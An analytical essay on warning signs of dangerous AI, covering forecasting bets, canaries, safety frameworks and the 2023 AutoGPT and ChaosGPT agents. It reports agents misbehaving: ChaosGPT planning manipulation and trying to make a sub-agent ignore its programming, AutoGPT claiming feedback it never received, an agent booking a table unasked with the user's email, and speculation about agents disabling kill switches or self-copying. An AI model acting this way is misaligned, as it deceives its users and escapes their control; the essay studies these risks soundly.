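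Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI is near, or odds of 1 to 9 (the numbers here are invented). An AI then does something that had a 95% chance of happening if danger is near and a 90% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the odds become 1.06 to 9 and the probability rises to about 10.5%. Even if the feat was astonishing, it should hardly change anyone's mind. If the two chances had been 60% and 5%, the likelihood ratio would have been 12, the odds 12 to 9, and the probability about 57%.

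This person would have learned more if the weak sign had not appeared. Its absence would have halved the odds, lowering the probability to about 5%. Similarly, a machine that played chess badly almost certainly lacked general intelligence, but Deep Blue's victory didn't show that it was generally intelligent.

Ratios for several signs can be multiplied only if each sign adds new information. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 12, would raise the same person's estimate from 10% to 94%. But scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together because they depend on much the same abilities, so a long list of good scores may be only slightly better evidence than one.

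Sceptics can see strong evidence of danger and still think catastrophe is unlikely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk from AI over the next century. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that the question that mattered most to their disagreement was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. If evaluators found one, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of about ten, nearly as high as in the invented example, but the sceptics would still be 99% confident that there would be no catastrophe.

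### The other four tests

Besides having a high likelihood ratio, a useful sign needs to appear early enough for people to act, be visible to the public, be hard to pass by shortcuts, and come with a response that people have agreed on beforehand.

Lead time matters because the sign with the highest likelihood ratio is the disaster itself. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* mentions a researcher who said an AI would have to take control of a data centre to change their mind. The post argues that this would probably be too late. The lead time needed depends on the response. A company can switch off a service in minutes, but governments need years to negotiate a treaty, so a sign that comes early enough for a shutdown may come too late for a treaty.

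A sign must also be visible, since people can't coordinate around something that only a few engineers know about. It helps a great deal if the capability is in a product that anyone can use. In spring 2023, people could download AutoGPT and see what it could do without having to trust OpenAI or a journalist. Wide availability is also part of the danger, because it lets anyone misuse the capability. ChaosGPT appeared within weeks because its creator didn't need a laboratory's permission.

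Public availability is a poor guide to how far AI has advanced. OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it seven months later, so people who judged the state of AI from public chatbots that winter were judging an older model. The leading developers still have stronger models than the ones they have released. This delay shortens the time the public has to react. If a danger arrives two years after the first model with an ability that warns of it, and the developer keeps that model private for seven months, the public has seventeen months.

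Yudkowsky argues that AI's first feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most, so a test for dangerous capability needs to rule out passes that take less ability than expected. Choosing the test in advance can make such passes more likely, since developers may train for it, and a company with a product to sell will want to announce that it has passed. A good test therefore uses new problems, requires many different abilities, and doesn't depend on a single result that could be luck.

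The last test, which has less to do with evidence, is whether people have agreed in advance on a response. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* observes that crises make new policy possible, but that the policies that pass are often the ones that are ready and look easy. If nobody has agreed on a response, people have to argue at the same time about what the sign means and what to do about it. Anyone who would lose money from the response then has a good reason to dispute the sign.

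### Canaries and the time they leave

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed some warning signs for AI that he called canaries, after the caged birds coal miners carried because they collapsed from bad air before people did. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on LessWrong, reprints his article with objections. Etzioni rejected victories at games as canaries, arguing that people had done most of the work by framing the problem and designing the solution. He also rejected the full Turing test, because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level.

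Etzioni suggested four signs instead. AI might start to formulate its own learning problems, as a teenager does who decides to take driving lessons and then to practice parallel parking. Cars might drive themselves as well as people do. An AI doctor might interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. An assistant such as Alexa might hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Alexa had answered "I don't know that one" when he told it that his trophy was too large to fit into his carry-on and asked what he should do.

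As of late 2026, the conversational canary has been dead for about four years, and any current chatbot can work out that the trophy is too large. The canary for learning problems is dying. AI agents do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, including some experiment selection and data preparation, though people still set most of the larger goals. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen, whereas a human driver can go almost anywhere. Language models have matched or beaten doctors in trials where actors played patients over text chat, yet no AI does the whole of a doctor's job. This is partly because of licensing and liability, which have little to do with how capable the AI is. Informed people can still disagree about whether these last three canaries have died.

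AI that could frame its own learning problems, or do everything a doctor does, would be better evidence than AI that plays chess. The *Response* accepts that either ability would mean human-level AI was close, but objects that the warning might come too late. Etzioni wrote that after one of these canaries collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and identify red lines that AI mustn't cross. If a collapse means that human-level AI is close, there may not be enough time for these preparations, which could take many years. The *Response* compares his plan to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak gives warning of a pandemic.

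Etzioni wanted to wait because he thought that preparing for very unlikely disasters on the grounds that they would be terrible was like Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God in case hell exists. He thought such reasoning could justify almost anything. The *Response* answers that people wear seat belts even though a car accident today is much less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. This answer seems right, but neither it nor Etzioni's list shows how much preparation is justified.

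His own views seem to have changed roughly as they should have. In 2020 he endorsed the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said this would hold until the canaries started dying. By April 2023, when chatbots could talk about most things, he could easily imagine agents becoming hard to control. The canary may not have been what changed his mind. But nobody else had promised to change their mind when he did, and no institution had committed to act.

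*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a more systematic way to find such signs. Researchers first ask experts what milestones lie between current AI and some event of concern. With machine learning researchers, it works better to ask about the limits of the methods they use every day than about the path to human-level AI, which is outside their expertise. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to any other that it would allow progress on. The canaries are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that everything beyond them depends on.

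To try this out, the pair used interviews in which 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields had described what machine learning still lacked. They drew the arrows themselves, so the map is only an illustration. The map produced three candidates. One was the ability to break an input into separate, abstract parts that can be recombined, which they thought would help with grammar and mathematics. The others were flexible memory and the ability to reason about things that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

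The method is designed to give lead time, since a canary comes early on the map. But *Artificial Canaries* warns that one milestone might lead very quickly to the next, and suggests adding time estimates to the maps. The candidates do badly on visibility, because it would be hard to tell when an AI had acquired any of them. BabyAGI, for instance, stored notes in a database and reused them, which an enthusiast could have called flexible memory. But the agent in the waterproof shoe example kept relying on a bad note and had no dependable way to revise it. Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some false positives like this in order to miss less. They were more worried that a good map would show developers what to work on next.

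### The alarm of April 2022

In April 2022, after a week of striking research papers from Google, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) estimated a chance of over 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. It asked whose job it was in effective altruism to raise the alarm, which nobody seems to have known, and suggested Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the movement's largest funder.

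The post suggested persuading AI experts to support limits on computing power, but nobody had agreed to this. A commenter who knew some of the movement's leaders offered to argue for any strategy that would work, and complained that the post contained no plan. Another feared that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly aimed bans just to appear active. The author soon retracted the call, though not the forecast, and accepted that the call was unlikely to produce the careful joint effort needed. The forecast looks much less rash now than it did then. The alarm failed because people had not agreed on a response, and better evidence alone would not have fixed that.

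Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, replied by offering to bet against the forecast. They listed seven events:

- AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.
- A developer trains one model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with hardware worth $1 billion.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
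- AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away, reliably and at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these had happened by the deadline. Someone who signed as Tomás B. took the bet for 1 January 2026, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the bet for 1 January 2030 and staked $1,500 against their $500.

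Some readers objected that a person could believe the original post and still refuse these terms. The 2026 bet made sense only for someone who thought two or more of the events were at least 50% likely by then, and the 2030 bet required at least 75%. The post had given its own scenario only a 30% chance. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them much more likely. Both points are fair, but such bets have another problem. People who expect a catastrophe don't expect to get much use from their winnings, so it is hard to learn anything from their reluctance to bet.

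Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. They had not yet strictly lost, but Barnett thought they clearly would. By 2025 the benchmark and mathematics events had all happened, but the robot and Tesla events had not.

Barnett's account of what went wrong shows several ways a test can be easier to pass than it looks. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and scores were already rising fast. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, and when he finally downloaded the problems, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine methods. The previous record of 6.9% had also made MATH look harder than it was, because it came from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. In APPS, an incorrect program could sometimes pass all the checks. The Tesla target was below the human standard he had meant to set, since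 many people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, but he still thought he had been right about the dishes.

Barnett moved his AI forecasts earlier, but by less than his opponents might have hoped. His median date for AI that could do very well in college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median date for AI that would radically transform the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, which included the delays he expected from regulation, war or other setbacks. Contrary to what one reader thought, losing the bet did not oblige him to accept the original forecast of three to seven years, because he had never said that it would.

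### A gold medal that surprised few people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had attended the 2008 olympiad, was more careful to say in advance what he would conclude. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* he gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and that a silver or bronze would not change it. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

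In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress. The olympiad normally has two hard problems, but that year it had only one. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and an earlier Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. So the results showed only that AI's ability lay somewhere between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale, which people already knew.

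A commenter on Christiano's post, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, pointed out this weakness before the contest. The commenter noted that a specialised program could have scored 35 points out of 42 on the 2015 olympiad without coming close to solving the hardest problem. With four olympiads to choose from, an easy year was quite likely.

The medals were still some evidence. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI said that its model used general-purpose techniques and was not a specialised program built for the olympiad. Epoch AI also credited both systems with reliability, because each wrote five proofs without a logical gap in its only attempt. Proofs written in ordinary language can't be checked automatically, so this skill could carry over to other work that is hard to verify.

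Even with better questions, the medal would have had a problem as an alarm, because progress towards it was gradual. In 2021 both men thought an AI gold was unlikely, but by 2025 earlier results had removed most of the surprise. AISafety.info notes that Google DeepMind's system had come within one point of gold in 2024. People who had revised their views a little after each result had almost nothing left to learn when the gold came. Revising gradually is reasonable, but it means there may never be a day when everyone changes their mind together.

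People who reason less carefully may also get used to each new level of AI. The psychologist Rachit Dubey has found that people keep resetting their idea of what is normal, so slow changes don't alarm them even when the total change is large. In his experiments, people saw more urgency in a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter than in a curve of rising temperatures. This is an argument for signs with a clear yes or no answer, such as whether an AI wins a medal, even though they discard much of the information in the underlying scores.

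### Making money and taking over games

Masad's test, that an agent should make money, has an advantage over most benchmarks because it is harder to prepare for. Zvi added that the profit should preferably be legal and shouldn't be severely limited in size. He asked who would commit to the test in advance, and he asked people who rejected it what would make them worry instead. He suggested that those who already expected agents to pass it soon could start worrying now.

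An agent can still make a profit without being very capable. Its owner may have found the business idea and left only the routine work to the agent, or the agent may have been lucky. If 1,000 people each ran an agent that gambled with no skill and had an even chance of a profit each month, about one agent should have made a profit every month after ten months, and people would hear about that one. A convincing result would need to include the agents that lost money too.

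The strength of the evidence depends on how the agent made its money. A reader of Zvi's post said an agent that notices small price differences would be only a little alarming, and contrasted it with one that plants a false story in a newspaper and makes $100 million from the panic. The second agent would have shown that it could manipulate people and institutions, but it would also have done serious harm, so the more convincing version of the money test would give less warning.

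Games might be a safer way to test the same thing. The economist Alex Tabarrok suggested putting an AI character into a game to see whether it took over the world. Zvi proposed giving it a goal such as collecting as much gold as possible, in a game where seizing control is the best method, but not telling it to seize control. For example, if players can buy subscriptions with in-game currency, an agent could keep opening new accounts until it crowded out everyone else. He expected that an agent would eventually succeed, and that many people would dismiss the result because the game or the agent had been designed for it. He thought their objections would sometimes be accurate in the details but would still miss the main point.

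### Signs with a response attached

In 2021, Peter McCluskey, a writer on LessWrong, imagined scenarios that might make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, the author of a well-known book on AI alignment. He gave each scenario a probability, which he admitted he had made up. The scenarios can overlap, so the probabilities don't add up to 100%.

He thought there was a 20% chance that enormous investments in new AI companies would set off a valid alarm, and a 15% chance that they would set off a false one, so an alarm of this kind would be valid about 57% of the time. He gave a company spending $100 billion on computing in a year a 20% chance of setting off a valid alarm and a 10% chance of setting off a false one. These signs are public and might come a couple of years before AGI, but investors' enthusiasm alone can produce them. By 2024 a company with essentially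 no product had raised $1 billion, and Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion data centre, to be paid for over several years. Spending has grown a great deal since then, and many people have taken this as a sign of a bubble.

McCluskey was more pessimistic about accidents. He gave self-rewriting malware a 10% chance of causing an alarm about AI, and a 60% chance of causing major trouble that people would blame on something else, probably the humans who made it. He gave conspicuously misbehaving AI assistants a 30% chance of causing an alarm and a 30% chance of causing only publicity. He also imagined an AI that passed a demanding Turing test but wasn't clever enough to do anything dangerous, so people took the result as proof that AI was safe. The result would then make people calmer even though its likelihood ratio was above 1.

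A few of these scenarios depend on what AI can do, but most depend on how people choose to interpret it, and none comes with an agreed response. AI developers have tried to supply one in their published safety frameworks. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each framework lists capabilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold for one of these capabilities, the company is supposed to add stronger security or safeguards before going further. This is close to the alarm that Grace recommended building, with a rule that people write while they are calm.

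Of these proposals, framework thresholds therefore best meet the test of an agreed response. They can also give useful lead time if the company sets them well below the level at which real harm begins. They are weaker on visibility, because the company usually tests an unreleased model itself, decides what the results mean, and can rewrite the framework. In April 2023 Zvi predicted that testers of a GPT-5-level model would find abilities that everyone involved would once have called a reason not to release it, and that the developer would announce some safeguards, change its criteria and release the model anyway. Safeguards can be a good response, and some frameworks allow a release on those terms, but outsiders need to see the test results and the safeguards to know whether the company has solved the problem or only changed its criteria.

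In tests for dangerous capability, companies have an incentive to cheat by making their models look less capable. A company that wants an olympiad medal will do all it can to show what its model can do, but a company that wants to release a model would rather not find that it has crossed a threshold. A half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless. If the testers give a base model no tools or memory, they will miss whatever it could do inside a good scaffold, which somebody else may build after the release.

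## The case that auto-prompting agents were a warning

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether they could act dangerously on their own by copying themselves and gathering resources, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC ran preliminary experiments, without access to the final version, and found the model ineffective at this. The testers did use a simple scaffold, a loop that let the model run code. But they couldn't try every scaffold that other people would build, and about two weeks after the release anyone could download AutoGPT and start changing it.

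People who called the new agents a warning could mean that the agents were dangerous, that they were evidence of later danger, or that they might prompt people to act. Hardly anyone thought they were already dangerous. Zvi called AutoGPT harmless for now. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, takes the danger of AI escaping human control very seriously, but he wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that systems dangerous enough to do so did not yet exist. A few people worried that a stupid agent might hit on a clever plan by accident. Nobody could rule this out, but the serious case was about what the agents implied for the future and whether they would prompt people to act.

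### From answering questions to pursuing goals

Many people had taken comfort in thinking that a language model only answers questions. Zvi calls the hopeful version of this Plan A. A future model might be far better than people at many tasks, and people could ask it how to build safe fusion power plants without worrying that it would steer the world towards goals of its own. They could then use its answers to work out how to build agents safely. Zvi wasn't sure this was technically possible. It also required people not to turn models into agents on purpose, but AutoGPT did that, and it had reached number one on GitHub by the time he wrote.

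Bengio drew the same lesson, that a model with little or no agency could become a goal-driven system once someone wrapped a program around it. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had a similar worry, which MIT Sloan reported in May 2023. He feared that someone would eventually give AI the ability to create its own subgoals (intermediate goals that serve a larger one), and that it would soon start to seek control, which helps with almost any goal. He added that some versions of the technology could already create subgoals. BabyAGI did this crudely with its task list.

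With auto-prompting agents, a developer could no longer judge a model's safety from the model alone. Even if AutoGPT was a poor program, it was a warning because it showed how little work it took to turn a language model into an agent. Seth Herd, who had done academic research on cognitive biases, emphasized this in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023). He had expected people to build self-prompting systems, but not to produce a first version in about three days. He inferred that improvements might also be easier than people would have guessed. One reader found the programs frightening because they were "garbage python code" and still sort of worked, and expected the big laboratories to do the same thing in a much more principled way.

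Zvi was confident that laboratories had strong financial incentives to build true agents, since an agent that worked would be enormously useful. The writer Sarah Constantin thought the incentives were not so strong. Zvi could imagine that building one would be harder than he expected, but not that people would fail to see a big payoff in doing it.

An agent could also improve without changes to its scaffold if its owner replaced the base model with a better one. If a model handles 95% of calls correctly, an agent using it has less than a 1% chance of making a hundred calls without a mistake. At 99.5%, the chance is about 61%. A person chatting with the new model might notice only that it made fewer mistakes, while the agent would have gone from useless to fairly useful. Real agents can repair some of their errors, so the change should be less abrupt. Even so, an agent's poor results with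 GPT-4 were weak evidence about how it would do with GPT-4's successors. Zvi expected agents built on a GPT-5 to be much more robust and "a lot scarier".

### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, someone posted a video of a modified AutoGPT trying to destroy humanity. Kahn dates Richards's upload of the original program to six days earlier. According to *Choasgpt*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, the user had named the modified program ChaosGPT and ran it in continuous mode, in which nobody approves its actions. Its goals also included establishing global dominance and attaining immortality.

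According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the base model first wrote that it should find the most destructive weapons available to humans, so that it could plan how to use them. The agent then searched Google and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the model next wrote that ChaosGPT would need more power before it could have such a weapon, that manipulating people was the best way to get power, and that Twitter was the place to begin. The model also specified that the manipulation should be legal, possibly because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid helping with crimes.

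ChaosGPT also started a second agent, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT's model then wrote a plan to deceive it and tell it to ignore its programming. This didn't work, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

When Vice wrote about ChaosGPT, the experiment's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. In one, ChaosGPT asked what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba, and in the other it called for the elimination of human beings. It was trying to win an audience, and had more success once people started sharing it as a curiosity. Know Your Meme recorded about 112,000 views for the second tweet, and 119,000 for the video within a week. By 9 April the account was replying to strangers, and it promised one of them a reward under its future rule.

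*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it couldn't make successful long-term plans, hack into computers, or survive and spread. In *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the Center for AI Safety likewise thought the worst it could do was tweet about the bomb, but pointed out that if someone builds an AI capable of severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for that harm. If one user in 100,000 would give an agent a murderous goal (an invented figure), the chance that at least one user does so is about 63% with 100,000 users and over 99.99% with a million.

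Bengio described the same danger in a future where the method for building a rogue AI is public. Most people with genocidal wishes can't build a nuclear bomb because it requires huge capital and expertise, but they could build a rogue AI if the code were free and the hardware cheap. He noted that people took only a few months to find ways around ChatGPT's restrictions, and he expected that any hacker would eventually be able to write their own instructions for a freely available model.

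ChaosGPT was much better evidence of what people would do with a dangerous agent if they could download one than of how soon AI would become dangerous. In the first week that auto-prompting agents were available, someone asked one to end the world, which showed that it was a mistake to hope nobody would be foolish enough to try. ChaosGPT was almost no help in predicting when AI would become dangerous, because somebody would almost certainly have tried it whether dangerous AI was two years away or fifty. Its likelihood ratio on that question was therefore close to 1.

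It was less informative about the danger that worried most AI safety researchers, which is that an AI might do terrible harm in pursuit of a harmless goal. Their standard example is an AI that uses up the Earth's resources because it was told to make paperclips. One of Herd's readers argued that ChaosGPT was no more dangerous than AutoGPT would be if someone asked it to make cookies. Someone in the discussion also replied that it would be more instructive to watch an agent arrive at destroying humanity as a step towards something else. People did test this, at least as a joke. According to a reader of Zvi's post, the most common trial task on AutoGPT's chat server was to make paperclips. Another reader reported that in one such run the agent recognised the danger and switched to researching AI safety. It probably did so because people had written so much about paperclips and AI, so the run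 is weak evidence that an agent would notice the danger in a less famous goal.

### Taking the human out

ChaosGPT also showed how readily people would give up control over an agent. Its creator used AutoGPT's continuous mode even though the documentation advised against it. Another user ran AutoGPT with administrator rights because it wouldn't work on their computer without them. Even people who aren't usually reckless could make such choices, because approving every step is tedious and they want an agent to work while they do something else.

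The Center for AI Safety saw auto-prompting agents as a step towards dangerous deployment, even though they struggled to plan ahead and repeated their mistakes. Zvi expected economic pressure to lead people to give agents more and more authority, and to have them put less weight on damage to others if that helped them reach their goals.

One of his readers responded by writing a kill switch for AutoGPT. Another approved but warned that a more capable agent might notice the switch and remove it. Any other agents it had started would also need to stop when it did. These problems hardly mattered in April 2023, when the user could close the program, but they would be serious for an agent that could copy itself to other people's computers.

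### Agent overhang

Zvi nonetheless concluded that it was good for people to build agents immediately, while the base models were still weak. He wanted to avoid an agent overhang, a stock of model ability that could suddenly become dangerous once someone built a good scaffold for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the ability of base models doubles every year, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, and a good scaffold lets an agent use half of it. At level 15, an agent can do real but recoverable harm, and at level 35 it can do irrecoverable harm. If people build good scaffolds from the start, agents reach levels 5, 10, 20 and 40 in successive years. The third year's agents cause some frightening but recoverable failures, and people have a chance to react before the fourth. If nobody builds a scaffold until the fourth year, the base models are the same, but the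 first agents are at level 40 and people have had no smaller failures to learn from.

This reasoning is behind what Zvi calls Plan B. People were clearly going to turn AI into agents eventually, so he preferred that they start with models too weak to do much. He hoped a gradual rise from there would bring "fire alarms" and other chances to correct mistakes, and he wanted people to experiment at every stage to find out how much damage agents could do. He used "fire alarm" loosely here, because the failures he had in mind would at first be smoke, or warning shots if serious enough, and people would still have to agree on what they meant.

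The argument is persuasive if two conditions hold. First, good scaffolds must be able to draw out much more of a model's ability than people had seen, because otherwise there is no overhang to remove. Second, people must be unable to refrain from building agents, because otherwise they could wait until they knew how to do it safely. AutoGPT's popularity was excellent evidence for the second condition but poor evidence for the first, since nobody yet knew how much a better scaffold could get out of GPT-4.

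### Goals in plain English

Herd was both more frightened and more hopeful than this. Watching ChaosGPT gave him his first visceral fear that AGI would destroy humanity. He called easily built agents "terrible news" for anyone who wanted AI to advance slowly, and predicted an internet full of them within a year. Since anyone could set one up, he expected a world with many AGIs under many people's control. He suggested that preventing hostile ones would require very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption, which would be an enormous loss of privacy. He described the post as hurried and written with his head spinning.

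His hope concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers had worried for years about how to specify a goal to a machine mathematically without leaving out something important, but the user of an auto-prompting agent types the goal in English. In the discussion of Zvi's post, a commenter whose views matched Herd's gave the example of telling an agent to make a lot of money selling shoes but also to make the world a better place. The agent would try to do both. The user could also tell it to check with them before doing anything that might hurt someone. And since the agent plans in English, people can read its plans and see where they go wrong.

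Another of Zvi's readers tested whether a model would misunderstand such a goal in a catastrophic way. The reader described an AI assistant that responds to a request to end cancer by killing all life on Earth, and asked GPT-3 four times whether the assistant had satisfied the request. The reader counted two of the answers as technically yes. Someone else asked GPT-4 the same question four times. Its answers condemned the killing but were hard to classify, and when asked to reduce each one to yes or no, it answered no all four times. The first reader thought this was very tentatively good news. But the test covered only one scenario and eight answers, and the same reader could imagine a badly designed scaffold that kept running while its log filled with warnings from the model.

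Herd listed several problems that giving agents goals in plain English doesn't solve. People can choose a bad goal. He was appalled by a suggestion that agents' overall goal should be to reduce suffering, which an agent could achieve by ending all life. An agent can misinterpret its goal or lose it among subgoals, and if it keeps learning, its behaviour may drift. Training might also have given the base model goals of its own. One reader added that agents might come to think in a compressed private language because it was more efficient, which would make their plans unreadable. Anyone with a freely available model can also retrain it to remove its ethical restraints, so plain English doesn't only help careful users. It also helped the creator of ChaosGPT.

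If Herd was right, these agents were a warning that dangerous AI might arrive sooner, but in a form that people could understand and direct better than the alternatives. Those advantages depend on agents continuing to do much of their planning in text that people can read, a design choice made in 2023 that later developers could abandon.

### The hope for a contained disaster

The LessWrong commenter who expected a "fire alarm-y disaster" imagined an agent doing something frightening, such as obtaining more access keys from OpenAI and using them to run copies of itself. OpenAI would cut it off, the public would panic, and governments would agree on treaties banning the training of larger models. But an agent running on a freely available model might be impossible to stop by the time it did anything so alarming. A reader of Zvi's post thought that even a current agent might, within six months,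 cause something bad enough to delay GPT-5.

In reply to the first commenter, someone asked whether anyone could tell that an AutoGPT agent was responsible. People won't restrict agents after an incident that they blame on an ordinary hacker. Restricting agents would be hard even when they are easy to identify. ChaosGPT announced its intentions in public, and one commenter wanted its author prosecuted. Another replied that nobody would make such things a crime until something bad had happened, and that any politician who tried would be mocked on every late-night show. This commenter expected the fear of looking foolish, which Yudkowsky had described, to stop a law.

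In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, Herd wrote that he was looking forward to the next public scares, and he had some evidence that scares change minds. Microsoft's Bing chatbot caused an uproar earlier in 2023 by behaving aggressively towards users, and some sceptics then took AI risk more seriously. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, still doubted that they were intelligent but had become more concerned about the dangers, particularly because companies were rushing to release them. Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast EconTalk, seemed to Herd to have been largely persuaded. Herd had happened to notice these two cases, and he admitted that he hadn't made a systematic review.

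A later LessWrong post, *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, gives a reason a scare might persuade people when arguments hadn't. People rarely picture a superhuman AI with goals of its own, but usually find it very worrying when they do. Seeing one might change their beliefs quickly, as happened with COVID-19. Herd's own reaction to ChaosGPT fits this, and *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes a similar change in a long-time sceptic after a much more serious incident.

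Herd also warned that safety advocates could waste the opportunity. As the evidence for climate change grew stronger, about half the public became more sceptical that humans were causing it. He thought this happened because people are socially rewarded for sharing their friends' beliefs, and he feared the same could happen with AI risk if advocates talked down to people or claimed too much certainty. In 2023 opinions about AI risk were still weak and didn't follow party lines, so he thought there was time to avoid this.

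### The price of starting early

The example of agent overhang assumed that base models improve at the same speed whether or not people build agents. That assumption is the weakest part of the case, because useful agents attract customers, investment and talent, and some of that goes into better base models. If the extra money makes ability double every eight months instead of every twelve, agents reach level 40 after two years instead of three, and the period in which their failures are recoverable is a third shorter. People then get some warnings but have one year less to prepare, and that year may be worth more than the warnings.

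A defender of early agents can answer that some of this progress would have happened later anyway, and that if hobbyists find the easy improvements to scaffolds in 2023, nobody can find them all at once in 2027. A reply to Herd also guessed that thousands of people were already working on such programs, in which case one programmer would have achieved little by holding back. These are good reasons not to despair over AutoGPT but much weaker reasons to help improve it, since a person can accept that others will build agents and still decline to speed up their arrival.

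The benefit of starting early also depends on people learning from small failures, and they may learn nothing or the wrong thing. If an agent wastes its owner's money, the owner can set a spending limit, but that gives no practice in handling an agent that conceals what it is doing. ChaosGPT's failure reassured some people. One of Herd's readers said that AutoGPT and similar agents had made them less worried about GPT-4 and its larger successors, because the planning was so bad. Another reader feared that people were learning to see it as a joke when an AI is told to hurt them.

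Zvi's argument for building agents early depends on people responding to the warnings, but he expected that they mostly wouldn't. He predicted that by the end of 2023 somebody would have released agents on the internet that nobody could control or shut down, and that attentive people would realise there was no good way to stop the next generation either. He thought most people would be in denial about what this implied.

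## The case that auto-prompting agents were not a fire alarm

Many of the people who dismissed AutoGPT in April 2023 had tried it and found that it didn't work. Even Zvi, who expected a lot from later versions, said at first that it had accomplished "nothing" so far, then qualified this because a few users found it quicker than a chatbot for market research. But he saw hardly anyone showing off results, as people with an exciting new program usually do.

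### What happened when people tried them

A reviewer for Tom's Hardware, a website for computer enthusiasts, spent a couple of weeks that April with AutoGPT and BabyAGI and couldn't find "a single practical use case" that either handled well. In his most successful session, AutoGPT took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to make a three-page website for a made-up design company. He had told it to write a privacy policy stating that the company collected no user data, but the policy it wrote listed the kinds of personal data the company might collect.

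AutoGPT also reported work that it couldn't have done. While writing a Windows tutorial, it proposed testing the text on a group of users to get their feedback. The reviewer wondered how it would find them, so he approved the step. About ten seconds later, AutoGPT wrote that it had refined the tutorial in response to the feedback, though the text had barely changed.

BabyAGI couldn't stick to a list when one user asked it for five tutorials. It wrote the first, then drew up a new list instead of going on to the second, and started again from the top, sometimes with a topic it had already covered.

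Chatterjee collected similar complaints in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*. Some users left AutoGPT running overnight and found in the morning that it had been stuck in a loop. One spent $10 and got nothing for it. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents for every thousand tokens it read and 6 cents for every thousand it wrote (a token is about three-quarters of a word). If the agent read 4,000 tokens and wrote 500 at each step, a fifty-step task cost $7.50 whether or not it succeeded.

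While others were disappointed, the computer science student Clayton O'Dell was impressed and alarmed by AutoGPT. In *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, published that summer in The New Atlantis, he describes asking it to find a good restaurant in Lyon with a free table for two. When its searches failed, it changed its code and tried another search engine. It then used his email address to book a table, which he hadn't asked it to do. O'Dell deleted everything he had downloaded.

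This may be a real case of an agent going beyond its instructions. But O'Dell doesn't mention a confirmation from the restaurant, and AutoGPT could report things that hadn't happened. His experiments also cost less than 20 cents in total, enough for fewer than 7,000 tokens of GPT-4, so most of the work probably ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

### AutoGPT's exam results

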